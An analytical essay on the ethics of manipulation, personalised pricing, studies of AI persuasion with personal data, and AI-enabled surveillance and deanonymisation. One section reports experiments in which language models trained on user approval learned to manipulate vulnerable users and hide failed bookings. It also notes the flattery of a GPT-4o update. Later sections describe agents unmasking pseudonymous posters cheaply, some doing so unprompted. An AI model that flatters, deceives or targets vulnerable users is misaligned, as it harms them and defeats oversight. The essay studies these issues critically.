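The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) explains why the common idea that manipulation bypasses a person's judgement is hard to turn into a definition. Taken literally, the idea covers subliminal advertising (if that worked as people imagine) but not guilt trips or nagging, because people think about these while they give in to them. A looser reading, which counts any influence that doesn't work by giving reasons, even covers dressing up for a job interview.

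*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides, and the person neither notices nor could easily find out. Persuasion and coercion, by contrast, are open, since someone who hears an argument or a threat usually knows what the other side is doing. Deception is a kind of manipulation that works through a false belief.

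On this account, personal data helps a manipulator because it reveals weaknesses specific to one person, such as debt or loneliness. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents describing the company's ability to detect when teenagers felt stressed, anxious or useless. Facebook replied that it had never used this to target adverts, but did not deny that it could. Susser and colleagues also imagine a bank that advertises high-interest loans to people desperate for money.

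Klenk objects in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation can also be obvious. One of Klenk's examples resembles the Target case. Zaire, an expert in online marketing, sees more and more adverts for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows why and tries to ignore them, but she still begins to doubt her plan not to have children. If manipulation has to be hidden, nobody has manipulated Zaire, simply because she understands online marketing. Klenk argues that whether someone has been manipulated should depend on what the marketer does, not on how alert the target is. Otherwise the obvious remedy would be to educate the public, when it might be better to restrain the people doing the manipulating.

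Klenk instead defines manipulation by the manipulator's indifference to reasons. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it shows that person a reason to do so. Klenk at first called this "carelessness", but explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the word suggested laziness, and manipulators are often cunning. The definition is deliberately broad and morally neutral. It includes parents who get a small child to do something by whatever method works, which Klenk suspects is often permissible.

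A third definition, by the philosopher Robert Noggle, is that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mistake can be a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or a fear out of proportion to the danger, or a weak-willed choice, such as giving in to nagging against one's better judgement. The definition is meant to cover both trickery and pressure. But pressure may not always work through weakness of will, since a person who gives in to a sulking friend may have sensibly decided that the argument isn't worth having.

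### A gambling offer, a health reminder and a price

The definitions differ on cases that involve predictions about individuals. Suppose a gambling app predicts a customer's low moods from her late-night sessions and recent losses, and sends her free bets at those times. A health app makes the same prediction from the same kind of data to remind her to take her antidepressants. A shop sets her price based on the most it estimates she would pay.

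| | Hidden influence | Indifference to reasons | Inducing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling offer | Manipulation, unless she can easily learn how the app times its offers | Manipulation, if the app chose the moment only because people bet more then | Manipulation, if she bets against her better judgement or overestimates her chances |
| Health reminder | Probably not, since it helps with a weakness instead of exploiting it | Depends on why the designers chose the message | Not unless it works by, for example, exaggerating a danger |
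| Personal price | Usually not, because she can see the price | Usually not, because the price is itself something to weigh | Only if the shop misleads her about the price |

The three definitions lead to largely the same conclusion about the gambling offer unless the app discloses what it is doing. Suppose its settings page explains that it sends offers when a customer's play suggests she is feeling low. The influence is then arguably no longer hidden, so the first definition may stop applying, even if she bets as much as before. Disclosure doesn't change the conclusion under the other two. The choice of definition therefore affects whether disclosure is a sufficient remedy.

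The health reminder app uses the same prediction as the other app, so the prediction alone does not determine whether a nudge is manipulative. For Susser and colleagues, that depends on whether the nudge is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness or helps to correct it. Klenk's definition is stricter about how the message is chosen. The reminder would be manipulative if the designers tested 20 messages and kept the one that got the most people to take their pills, without caring whether it reminded them why the pills mattered. It might still be justified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers do not think manipulation is always wrong, and many would say that a strong enough benefit can outweigh what is bad about it.

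The price is the hardest case. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, for whom manipulating a person "perverts the way that person reaches decisions" rather than interfering with their options. A higher price makes one of the customer's options worse, but she can still weigh it as she would any other price. The shop hides only how it calculated the price. It would be manipulating her if it presented the price as a discount from a "usual" price that nobody pays, or added a false countdown to rush her. Without such tricks, the usual complaint about a personal price is that it is unfair.

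### How personalised pricing works

The highest price at which a person would still buy something is her willingness to pay. A shop cannot observe it directly, but it can estimate how her chance of buying falls as the price rises. This is response prediction with the price as the thing that varies. If x is what the shop knows about her, p is the price and c is what the item costs the shop, the shop makes the largest expected profit by choosing the price that maximises:

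(p − c) × P(buys at price p | x)

Suppose an item costs a shop $8 and the shop has ten customers, three who would pay up to $20 and seven who would pay up to $12. If the shop must charge everyone the same, it makes a profit of $36 at a price of $20 and $40 at a price of $12, so it charges $12. If it can tell the two groups apart, it charges the three customers $20 and the others $12, and makes $64. The three each pay $8 more for the same item, and only the shop gains.

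A different mix of customers changes who benefits. If five of the ten would pay $20, the best single price is $20, and the other five buy nothing. With personal prices, the shop would still charge the first five $20 but would also sell to the rest at $12. Both examples assume the shop correctly estimates what each customer would pay. If it overestimates, the customer will either pay too much or leave.

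Dubé and Misra (2023), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, tested personal prices with ZipRecruiter, an American recruitment site. They estimated that these prices would raise profits by 19% compared with the best single price. More than 60% of customers would pay less, but customers as a whole would be worse off. The customers were businesses advertising jobs, so the result may not apply to people buying groceries.

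A high willingness to pay can reflect a lack of alternatives rather than wealth. Someone without a car may accept a higher price because she can't reach another shop, and someone with a sick child may not have time to look for one. Charging such people more exploits their situation, even if it involves no manipulation.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, but a company can send free bets to depressed customers without anyone deciding to do so. A program that chooses messages to maximise clicks estimates P(click | x, message) for each user and sends the message with the highest probability. It learns these probabilities by trying messages and recording the results. The calculation treats a click that a person has good reason to make the same as one she will regret.

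Personal data can make manipulation pay where it otherwise wouldn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company trains a chatbot to earn users' approval. Honest replies please 70% of users of every kind. Flattering replies that encourage bad decisions please only 40% of most users, but 95% of a vulnerable group that makes up 2% of the total. Then:

honest replies for everyone: 70% approval

flattering replies for everyone: 0.98 × 40% + 0.02 × 95% = 41.1%

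flattering replies for the vulnerable only: 0.98 × 70% + 0.02 × 95% = 70.5%

Training favours honesty unless the chatbot can tell users apart, in which case it favours manipulating the 2%. The company would then see only that average approval had risen by half a percentage point.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to win approval from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and booking tickets. The models learned to encourage harmful habits and to hide failed bookings when that earned approval. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to recognise those users and behaved normally with most others. Safety training, or using another model to filter out bad replies, helped in some cases but led to subtler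 manipulation in others. Because language models played the users, the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it would with real people.

Training on real users' approval has also caused problems in a released product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later attributed this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The flattery was general, and OpenAI did not report that the model had learned to pick out vulnerable users.

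In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) optimised models directly for changing people's minds. They used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would shift a person's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made two openly available Llama models more persuasive by an average of 2.32 points on a 100-point scale. Across the study, the training and prompting methods that increased persuasion also made the models' factual claims less accurate, which seems to have been a side effect of optimising for persuasion.

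Whether such cases count as manipulation depends on whether manipulation requires intent. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a blog post that draws on Klenk's work, suggests asking instead whether the influence is accidental. If a recommender optimised to increase betting keeps sending free bets to people in low moods because they then bet more, its influence is not accidental, even if no employee knows about the pattern. This test seems more useful for such systems. It also leaves people responsible, since somebody at the company chose to maximise betting and could have checked who was losing money.

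### Adverts matched to personality

Nearly all the experiments on personal data and influence measure persuasion, such as a change of opinion or a purchase, rather than manipulation. A message that changes someone's mind by telling her something true and relevant would count as a success in these studies. Their results therefore show how much more persuasive personal data makes a message, whether or not the message persuades fairly.

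The best-known evidence for a large effect comes from Facebook adverts. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) describes three campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. The researchers used Likes to find audiences that were probably extraverted or introverted, or high or low in openness, and wrote adverts to suit each. Adverts that matched the audience's personality received up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. Purchases were very rare, with 390 of about 3.1 million people buying something in the largest campaign.

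Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected that the people who saw each advert had not been chosen at random. The researchers chose the audiences, but Facebook's software selected which members of an audience saw which advert, and it favours people who seem likely to respond. An advert for extraverts might therefore have reached keener shoppers than an advert for introverts, even within the same audience. Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. They may be right, but we can't tell from the campaigns, because nobody knows how the software divided up the audiences.

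### GPT-4 in a debate

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents were given six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 was also instructed to use these facts to be more convincing. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

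When GPT-4 had the personal data, the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when they debated an uninformed human. The study's best-known figure, 64.4%, is the same result in another form:

1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

In other words, if one leaves out cases where the two would be equally persuasive, GPT-4 with personal data would beat a human opponent 64.4% of the time. This compares a machine that has data with a human who has none, so it mixes the effect of the machine with the effect of the data. The two can be separated approximately by multiplying odds ratios:

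GPT-4 with data against humans = GPT-4 without data against humans × GPT-4 with data against GPT-4 without

1.81 ≈ 1.22 × 1.49

The last number, 1.49, measures what the data added. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (September 2026) attributed that to a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds, with a 95% confidence interval of −2.9% to +127.6%, so the data may have helped a great deal or not at all. Judging from the width of that interval, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the data raised the odds by about 84% or more.

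Other results from the study also make it hard to tell what effect the data had. Human debaters were estimated to be slightly less persuasive with the data, though the difference was not significant. GPT-4's arguments were very similar in style with and without the data. In every group except the one facing GPT-4 with access to the data, people's opinions tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue. So part of GPT-4's advantage may be that it avoided this reaction.

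A comparison with human opponents also depends on how good the humans are at persuading. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and people, though results varied widely between studies. Only one of the 12 comparisons involved personalisation, and it came from the debate experiment, so the meta-analysis adds no new evidence on the effect of personal data.

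### What the data adds when the model stays the same

The better comparison is between the same model with and without personal data. Hackenburg and colleagues made it with far more people. In their three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about a political issue and rated their agreement before and after. The researchers tried three ways of using personal data:

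- They gave the model the person's initial opinion and her explanation of it.
- They trained the model on earlier conversations together with the participants' opinions and nine facts about them, such as their age and party.
- They gave the same information to the second model that picked the most persuasive reply.

On average, personal data increased the shift in opinion by 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). None of the three methods added more than one point. Other changes had larger effects. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. The shifts produced by two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.50 points; the versions were thought to be equal in size, but OpenAI had trained them differently in the final stage.

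This does not contradict the corrected debate result. Assuming people's ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, an extra 0.43 points would correspond to raising the odds by about 3%, which is well inside the interval Salvi and colleagues reported. The two studies differ mainly in precision. Hackenburg and colleagues had enough participants to detect an effect that would have been too small to detect among the few hundred people who debated GPT-4. Personal data may also help more in a debate than in an ordinary conversation, but the smaller study is too imprecise to show this.

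In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found little benefit from tailoring messages to the reader's traits and beliefs. Their AI-written messages changed people's attitudes, but the tailored ones were not much more persuasive than a single generic message. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* reports a similar result for GPT-4, regardless of which personal attributes it used or how many. The article suggests that the best argument for a policy may be the same for everybody, and that GPT-4 may have been wrong about what narrowly defined groups believe. The second explanation fits the stereotypes that Zaman and Garimella found when Llama guessed users' traits, although better models might make fewer such mistakes.

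Some studies that seem to support personalised adverts do not test whether personalisation helps. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) found that personality-matched adverts by language models did as well as matched adverts by human experts. The 400 participants chose the models' adverts 51.1% of the time. This suggests that language models can tailor adverts as well as experts can, at much lower cost, but not that tailored adverts work better than others. In a second experiment, with 800 people, the AI-made adverts used general techniques such as appeals to authority or scarcity, and people preferred them to human-made ones 59.1% of the time.

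### Donation appeals and heart rates

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) clarified the role of the comparison by including both generic and wrongly personalised messages. Participants saw six posts from cancer charities and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some posts suited the reader's age group, sex, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and others were written for a very different person. For example, a deeply religious older man on the right would see a post for a young, non-religious woman on the left. Human writers and GPT-4.5 each wrote posts of all three kinds.

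In the first experiment, with 658 people, personalised posts did not raise significantly more money than generic ones. In the second, with 642, a personalised post received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for a generic post and 11.0% for a wrongly personalised one. The gain was only about a quarter of a cent, but it is one of the few clear benefits from tailoring alone, and it was measured by what people did with real money.

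The measured benefit of personalisation depends on what personalised posts are compared with. In the second experiment, readers rated the persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's personalised posts at an average of 4.93 out of 7, its generic posts at 4.94 and its wrongly personalised posts at 4.55. Comparing only the personalised and wrongly personalised posts would have suggested a gain of 0.38 points, even though personalised posts were rated no more persuasive than generic ones. Much of the evidence from the 2017 Facebook campaigns came from comparing matched with mismatched adverts, so it may overstate the benefit in the same way.

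The low score for wrongly personalised posts also suggests that bad inferences can make a message less persuasive than no inferences. An advertiser that relies on a broker's guesses may do worse than one that sends everyone the same post. But the mismatched posts in this experiment were wrong about nearly every trait, whereas a typical broker's file would get some right.

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, used data about a person's momentary state instead of lasting traits. Their 24 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and argued with a chatbot based on GPT-4 Turbo. In some conversations, the chatbot received measurements of their heart rate and pupil size after each turn. In the first two of their four conversations, when participants did not know this, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a 7-point scale if it had the measurements. Across all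 four, they moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without.

These differences are large, but the measurements may not have caused them. The researchers gave the chatbot the measurements together with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, and they removed both together. A chatbot told to pay attention to someone's mood might do better even without the measurements. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the measurements, and a more assertive style may itself be persuasive. A test that replaced the measurements with random numbers would help separate these explanations.

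| Study | Personal data | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | Human opponents without data | Odds 81% higher |
| Salvi and colleagues, corrected | Six demographic facts | GPT-4 without data | Odds 49% higher, not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions and, in two methods, nine further facts | Models without personal data | 0.43 points out of 100 |
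| Caffier and colleagues, first experiment | Age group, sex, politics and religiosity | Generic posts | No significant difference in donations |
| Caffier and colleagues, second experiment | Age group, sex, politics and religiosity | Generic posts | 2.6% more of a ten-cent bonus |
| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size | Same chatbot without the data or the instructions | 0.57 points on a 7-point scale |

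Together, the experiments suggest that a few facts about a person add little to a message that is already persuasive. A campaign is therefore unlikely to transform its results just by giving a language model its voters' ages and party affiliations. The finding is less relevant to the gambling app, which does not need to write a different message for each customer.

### Choosing the person and the moment

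Personal data can influence what a message contains, who receives it and when it arrives. Most of these experiments varied only the content. The researchers assigned people to messages at random to make the comparison fair, which meant they could not pick the most susceptible people. A company can do so by ranking its customers by predicted response. In the Criteo data, such a ranking captured most of an advert's effect, even though the advert was not tailored.

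An average can also hide large effects on a few people. The 0.43-point gain that Hackenburg and colleagues found could mean that nearly everyone moved by a fraction of a point, or that 2% of people moved by 21.5 points and the rest did not move at all. The second pattern would be much more worrying, and a company could exploit it if it could identify that 2% in advance.

There is even less evidence about timing. If the free bet works, it is because it arrives on a bad evening, whereas participants in a survey experiment log in when it suits them. Wei and colleagues came closest to testing this, but their chatbot adapted its replies within a conversation and did not choose when to start one. Their participants also argued about everyday opinions, with no money at stake.

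The experiments were also short. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from one experiment again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a single conversation with GPT-4o, lasting about nine minutes, remained. This result doesn't show whether the effects of many conversations would add up, or whether people would get used to the chatbot and stop listening. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, personalised chatbots did not become more influential than the ordinary one, but they were giving advice on relationships and had no instructions to sell or persuade.

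Survey experiments can exaggerate effects as well as miss them. Participants are paid to read the message, while most people scroll past an advert or close a chat they find tedious. Participants also have little reason to resist persuasion, since changing a questionnaire answer has no consequences for them. A gain of 0.43 points in such an experiment could be even smaller outside it.

The data in these studies also differed from the records that companies hold. Most of the researchers gave the models what people had said about themselves, such as their age, politics or opinions. A gambling company knows which offers each customer accepted last month and how much she then lost. The reply-picking model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained on personal data came closest to testing such knowledge. It learned from thousands of conversations what tended to work on different kinds of people, but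 it too added less than a point. However, it had no history of what had worked on the same person before, and its task was to change political opinions, which may be harder than persuading someone to place one more bet.

The studies also don't show whether people's judgement suffered. Klenk and Hancock (2019), replying to Susser and colleagues, argue that researchers should test whether manipulative technology makes people less autonomous rather than assume that it does. Counting changed opinions is not enough to test this. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the models persuaded people mainly by giving them more facts, which resembles ordinary argument, but the facts were less reliable when the models were most persuasive. A better test would later tell people how and why the message had reached them, then ask whether they still agreed with their decision. A gambling company could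 send the free bet at random times to some customers and at predicted low points to others, then compare their losses and regrets. It could compare the losses within weeks, but it would have little reason to publish the result.

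## Surveillance: finding, ranking and identifying people

An agency that wants to arrest someone or cancel their visa has to know who they are, whereas a gambling company can time a free bet without knowing the customer's name. Surveillance, the systematic observation of people, can also protect them, as when a bank monitors card payments for signs of theft.

Inference makes three surveillance tasks easier. An agency can rank a population by a score and start with the people at the top. It can search records for everyone who has a certain trait or was in a certain place. It can also identify the person behind an anonymous record. An agency could combine these tasks, for instance by searching a forum for critics of the government, ranking them by influence and then identifying them.

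### Ranking people: the Chicago list

In 2013 the Chicago police tried out a list of 426 people whom a model rated as most likely to be involved in gun violence. The model relied mainly on arrest records. People scored higher if the police had arrested them with someone who was later killed, or with an associate of such a person. Local commanders received the names and were supposed to step in before anyone was shot.

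Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, evaluated the pilot in 2016. Over about a year, three of Chicago's 405 homicide victims were on the list, a recall of 0.7%. Precision was also 0.7%, because three of the 426 people on the list were killed. The model still had some value for ranking people by risk. People on the list were nearly 50 times as likely to be killed as the average resident, whose chance was about 0.015% in a city of about 2.7 million.

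The pilot does not seem to have protected the people on its list. They were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people not on it, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The RAND researchers suggested that officers had turned to the list for suspects after shootings because they had received little guidance on what else to do with it. Later versions scored nearly 400,000 people. The police stopped using the scores in 2019. The city's inspector general then criticised the scores as unreliable and objected that they could count arrests that never led to a conviction.

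### Finding everyone who was there

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Witnesses and camera footage showed that he had come from the corner of a neighbouring church, apparently talking on a mobile phone, but the police could find out nothing more. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), they then obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to provide data on every phone it had located within 150 metres of the credit union around the time of the robbery.

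Google first gave the police a list of phone locations without names, covering half an hour on either side of the robbery. The police narrowed the list and received two hours of movements for the phones still on it. They narrowed it again, and Google gave them the names of three people. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and moved towards a residential area straight afterwards. After further police work, a grand jury charged him.

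Macdonald (2026) points out in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail* that such warrants reverse the order of most investigations. The police here started with a place and looked for people, rather than looking for evidence against a suspect they already had.

An agency can search for people who hold a particular opinion in the same way. In 2025 the US government reportedly used AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for apparent supporters of Hamas, whose visas it intended to revoke. But searching by opinion is much less reliable than searching by location. Google's records placed a phone to within about 20 metres, while a model has to infer support for Hamas from posts that may be ironic, quoted or badly translated. People also disagree about what counts as support.

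### Naming the person behind an account

People who post under a pseudonym often reveal enough for a patient investigator to identify them, but most have been safe because nobody would spend hours doing it. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) tests whether language models have removed that protection. The researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, web links and other direct identifiers. An agent (a language model that can search the web by itself) then tried to identify each user from the summary.

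The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 users (67%) and gave 25 wrong names, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, which works out to at most about $6 per correct name.

Lermen and colleagues argue that only the cost of identifying people has changed, since the agent uses the same clues that a skilled investigator would recognise but follows them up in minutes rather than hours. Staab and colleagues had made the same argument about inferring traits. A lower cost makes more people worth identifying. A police force could always assign a detective to one anonymous critic, but at these prices it could try to identify 10,000 of them for between $10,000 and $40,000.

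The success rate would probably be lower for such critics. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their edited profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, because people who link to their LinkedIn pages may never have cared about anonymity. They expect wrong guesses to be no more common among other users. Even if they are right, a larger share of the names the agent gave would be wrong, because fewer would be correct. The agent gave a wrong name for 7.4% of the users in the study. If it did the same in a more careful group but correctly identified only 7.4% of them, half of its names would be wrong.

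An agency could avoid many of these mistakes by acting only when the model is confident. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested 15 model set-ups on 822 synthetic interviews, each based on public information about a real person. The five best set-ups identified 47% to 48% of the people. For six set-ups with web search, 18% to 45% of the proposed names were right, compared with 89% to 97% of those proposed with high confidence. The people in the test were relatively easy to find because the interviews drew on their public web pages. Two of the five best set-ups used models that anyone can download and run, so it is hard for the developers to prevent this use.

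There is less evidence about people who expected to remain anonymous. Lermen and colleagues also tried their agent on 33 scientists whose interviews Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. They judged that it identified nine correctly and two incorrectly, but could not fully verify this. The agent refused or gave no name for the other 22.

Older programs could already identify people from structured records. Netflix once published film ratings without its customers' names, and researchers matched some of the ratings to named accounts on a film website. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the exercise with very few ratings per person. Language-model agents identified 79.2% of the people, compared with 56.0% for a conventional matching program. The agents also sometimes identified people during harmless tasks, without being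 asked to.

The gain is much larger for ordinary text. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At a threshold where 99% of the proposed matches were correct, the language models found 45.1% of the true matches, compared with 0.1% for an adapted version of the Netflix method.

People who write more are also easier to find. Lermen and colleagues tried to match Reddit users' comments in a large film forum to the same users' comments in smaller ones. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of the users who had mentioned just one film in both places, and 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

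### From advertising to government agencies

Government agencies can often buy information about people instead of inferring it from their posts. Many phone apps share their users' locations with advertising companies, and data brokers resell this data, which the US Department of Homeland Security calls commercial telemetry data. Villegas Bravo (2024) writes in *DHS Disregards Internal Policies and Avoids Fourth Amendment Protections* that it can form a detailed timeline of a phone's location. The records usually contain an advertising ID instead of a name, but that offers little protection. Lermen and colleagues cite research in which four places and times were enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset. A phone that is at one address every night and another every working day usually belongs to someone who lives at the first and works at the second.

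The DHS Office of Inspector General (2023) found that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Secret Service bought such data without first completing legally required privacy assessments. *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements* (Cox, 2026) reports on an internal document showing that CBP had used location data from the online advertising industry to track phones. ICE has bought access to similar tools.

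The FBI has changed its position on buying location data. In 2023 its director, Christopher Wray, told Congress that the bureau was not then buying location data derived from internet advertising, though it had in the past. At a Senate hearing on 18 March 2026, Senator Ron Wyden asked Wray's successor, Kash Patel, whether that was still true and whether he would commit to not buying Americans' location data (Mackey, *Kash Patel Admits Under Oath FBI Is Buying Location Data on Americans*, Guardian). According to FedScoop (2026), Patel replied that the FBI "uses all tools" and buys commercially available information in ways consistent with the Constitution. Journalists took this as confirmation that the purchases include location data. That is the natural reading of his answer, but the answer does not show how much the bureau buys or about whom.

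The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency told the same hearing that his agency also buys commercially available information, CyberInsider reports. In a speech a week earlier, Wyden complained that the nominee to lead the National Security Agency would not commit to the agency's past policy against buying Americans' location data (Wyden, 2026, *Wyden Calls on Senate to Reform Mass Surveillance*).

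### Whether agencies may buy what they need a warrant to demand

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's past locations from a phone company. In *Chatrie*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, the Court extended the amendment's protection to location data held by Google. The government argued that Chatrie had given up his privacy by letting Google collect the data. The Court rejected this because people have to expose such data to use ordinary services on their phones, and because Google repeatedly prompts them to turn on the recording. It also rejected the argument that a couple of hours of data was too little to count.

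The Court did not decide whether the geofence warrant itself was valid. Lower courts are divided over warrants that cover everyone near a place. In August 2026 Techdirt, a technology news site, reported that a federal judge in Mississippi had upheld the rejection of several warrants for "tower dumps", which list every phone that connected to a particular cell tower.

In both Supreme Court cases, the police compelled a company to hand over data, whereas a broker sells it willingly to advertisers and agencies. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, defends agencies' purchases by arguing that the data is already on the market, while Wyden considers them a violation of the Fourth Amendment (The Washington Times, 2026). *Chatrie* helps Wyden's argument because the Court based its decision on people's expectation of privacy in their location, and people whose weather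 app sells their movements may know even less about it than Google's users did. But a court could still find that people can't reasonably expect privacy in data that anyone can buy.

In November 2026 it was still unclear whether the government could keep buying personal data from brokers after *Chatrie*. Solove's *When Can the Government Get Your Data?* (2026) answers "Maybe". Congress could settle the question by statute. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, which Wyden and the Republican senator Mike Lee introduced in March 2026, would require federal agencies to get a warrant before buying personal information, according to Ban the Cams' *FBI is buying data that can be used to track people* (2026).

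### What intelligence agencies do with AI

Much less is public about intelligence agencies. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a November 2026 report focused on Britain, relies on leaked documents, procurement requests and officials' statements, and the campaign group acknowledges how much it had to infer.

| On record | Still unknown |
|---|---|
| In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6 described using AI to summarise material, suggest ideas and pick out key information from large amounts of data | Whose data it was, and what the agencies did with the results |
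| In 2025 the British government gave a national security technology fund an extra £330 million over four years | How much of the money will go to AI |
| The Financial Times reported in 2021 that Amazon had a contract to host data for British intelligence agencies | Which AI tools the agencies use on that data |
| Press reports in 2025 described the AI review of foreign students' accounts in the United States | How many accounts it covered, and how often it was wrong |

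Privacy International concludes from such evidence that agencies "appear" to use AI to gather and interpret public and private data. It thinks the tools can "likely" analyse sentiment, map relationships, track and predict people's movements, and identify targets. This is plausible, since companies already do most of these things with commercial data. But the evidence does not show how often agencies use the tools on ordinary people, or how accurate the results are. Outsiders have few ways to find out, because British intelligence agencies are exempt from many of the rules that apply to the rest of government.

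### Harms that do not depend on errors

Surveillance can cast suspicion on innocent people even when the records are accurate. The phone of someone visiting the church in Midlothian would have been inside the geofence, and Google would have been right to include it. The Verge reported in 2021 that Chicago police visited a man in 2013 because of his place on the list, although he had no history of violence. His neighbours suspected him of being an informer, and he was later shot twice. The model had rated him as likely to be involved in a shooting, and the police visit may have contributed to his being shot.

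Surveillance can also make people censor themselves. Someone deciding whether to criticise the government weighs what she hopes to achieve against the chance that officials will identify her and what they might do. She can only guess at that chance, so a program that identifies hardly anyone can silence as many people as one that works, provided they have heard of it. YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026) reports that ICE asked contractors to monitor nine social media platforms and record criticism every day. If the report is correct, people may hold back lawful criticism even if ICE never acts against anyone.

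Self-censorship is hard to measure because nobody can count posts that people decided not to write. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney studied reading instead. In 2016 he reported that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects had dropped suddenly after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance. The drop suggests that people were avoiding lawful reading. The evidence is not conclusive, because interest in a subject also rises and falls with the news, and Penney could not ask readers why they stayed away.

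Exposure harms people because the information is correct. 404 Media reported that the 2023 audit of purchased location data also found that a CBP official had used it to track coworkers for no investigative purpose. More accurate data would have made this misuse worse. The Supreme Court has observed that phone records reveal people's visits to private homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. People can have good reasons to keep such visits private even if they have done nothing wrong.

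### The case for these tools

The Midlothian investigation is a good argument for location searches, because the police had run out of leads and the search gave them three names. It worked partly because it began with a known crime, place and time. If 20 phones were inside the geofence and one was the robber's, each phone would have had a 5% chance of being his before the police looked at its movements, compared with one in 10,000 in the earlier example of searching a whole population for attackers. The police also investigated further before anyone was charged. However, they had a warrant, so the case does not show that agencies need to buy such data without one.

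Officials' general claims are harder to assess. Patel told the Senate that purchased data had produced "valuable intelligence", but judging that claim would require knowing which cases the data helped with and whether the FBI could have got the same data with a warrant. The government makes a similar claim for Section 702, a law under which agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) cites a government figure that over 60% of the daily intelligence briefing for the president draws on material gathered in this way. This shows that analysts use the material constantly, but not how much they would fail to learn without it.

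Cotton is right that it would be odd to forbid the FBI to buy data that a stalker or a foreign government could still buy. But this is also a reason to restrict the data's sale to any buyer. In June 2026 the Supreme Court backed the communications regulator's attempt to fine AT&T and Verizon over the sale of access to their customers' locations, Techdirt reported. Also, unlike other buyers, the FBI can arrest people, so its mistakes can harm them more than an advertiser's can.

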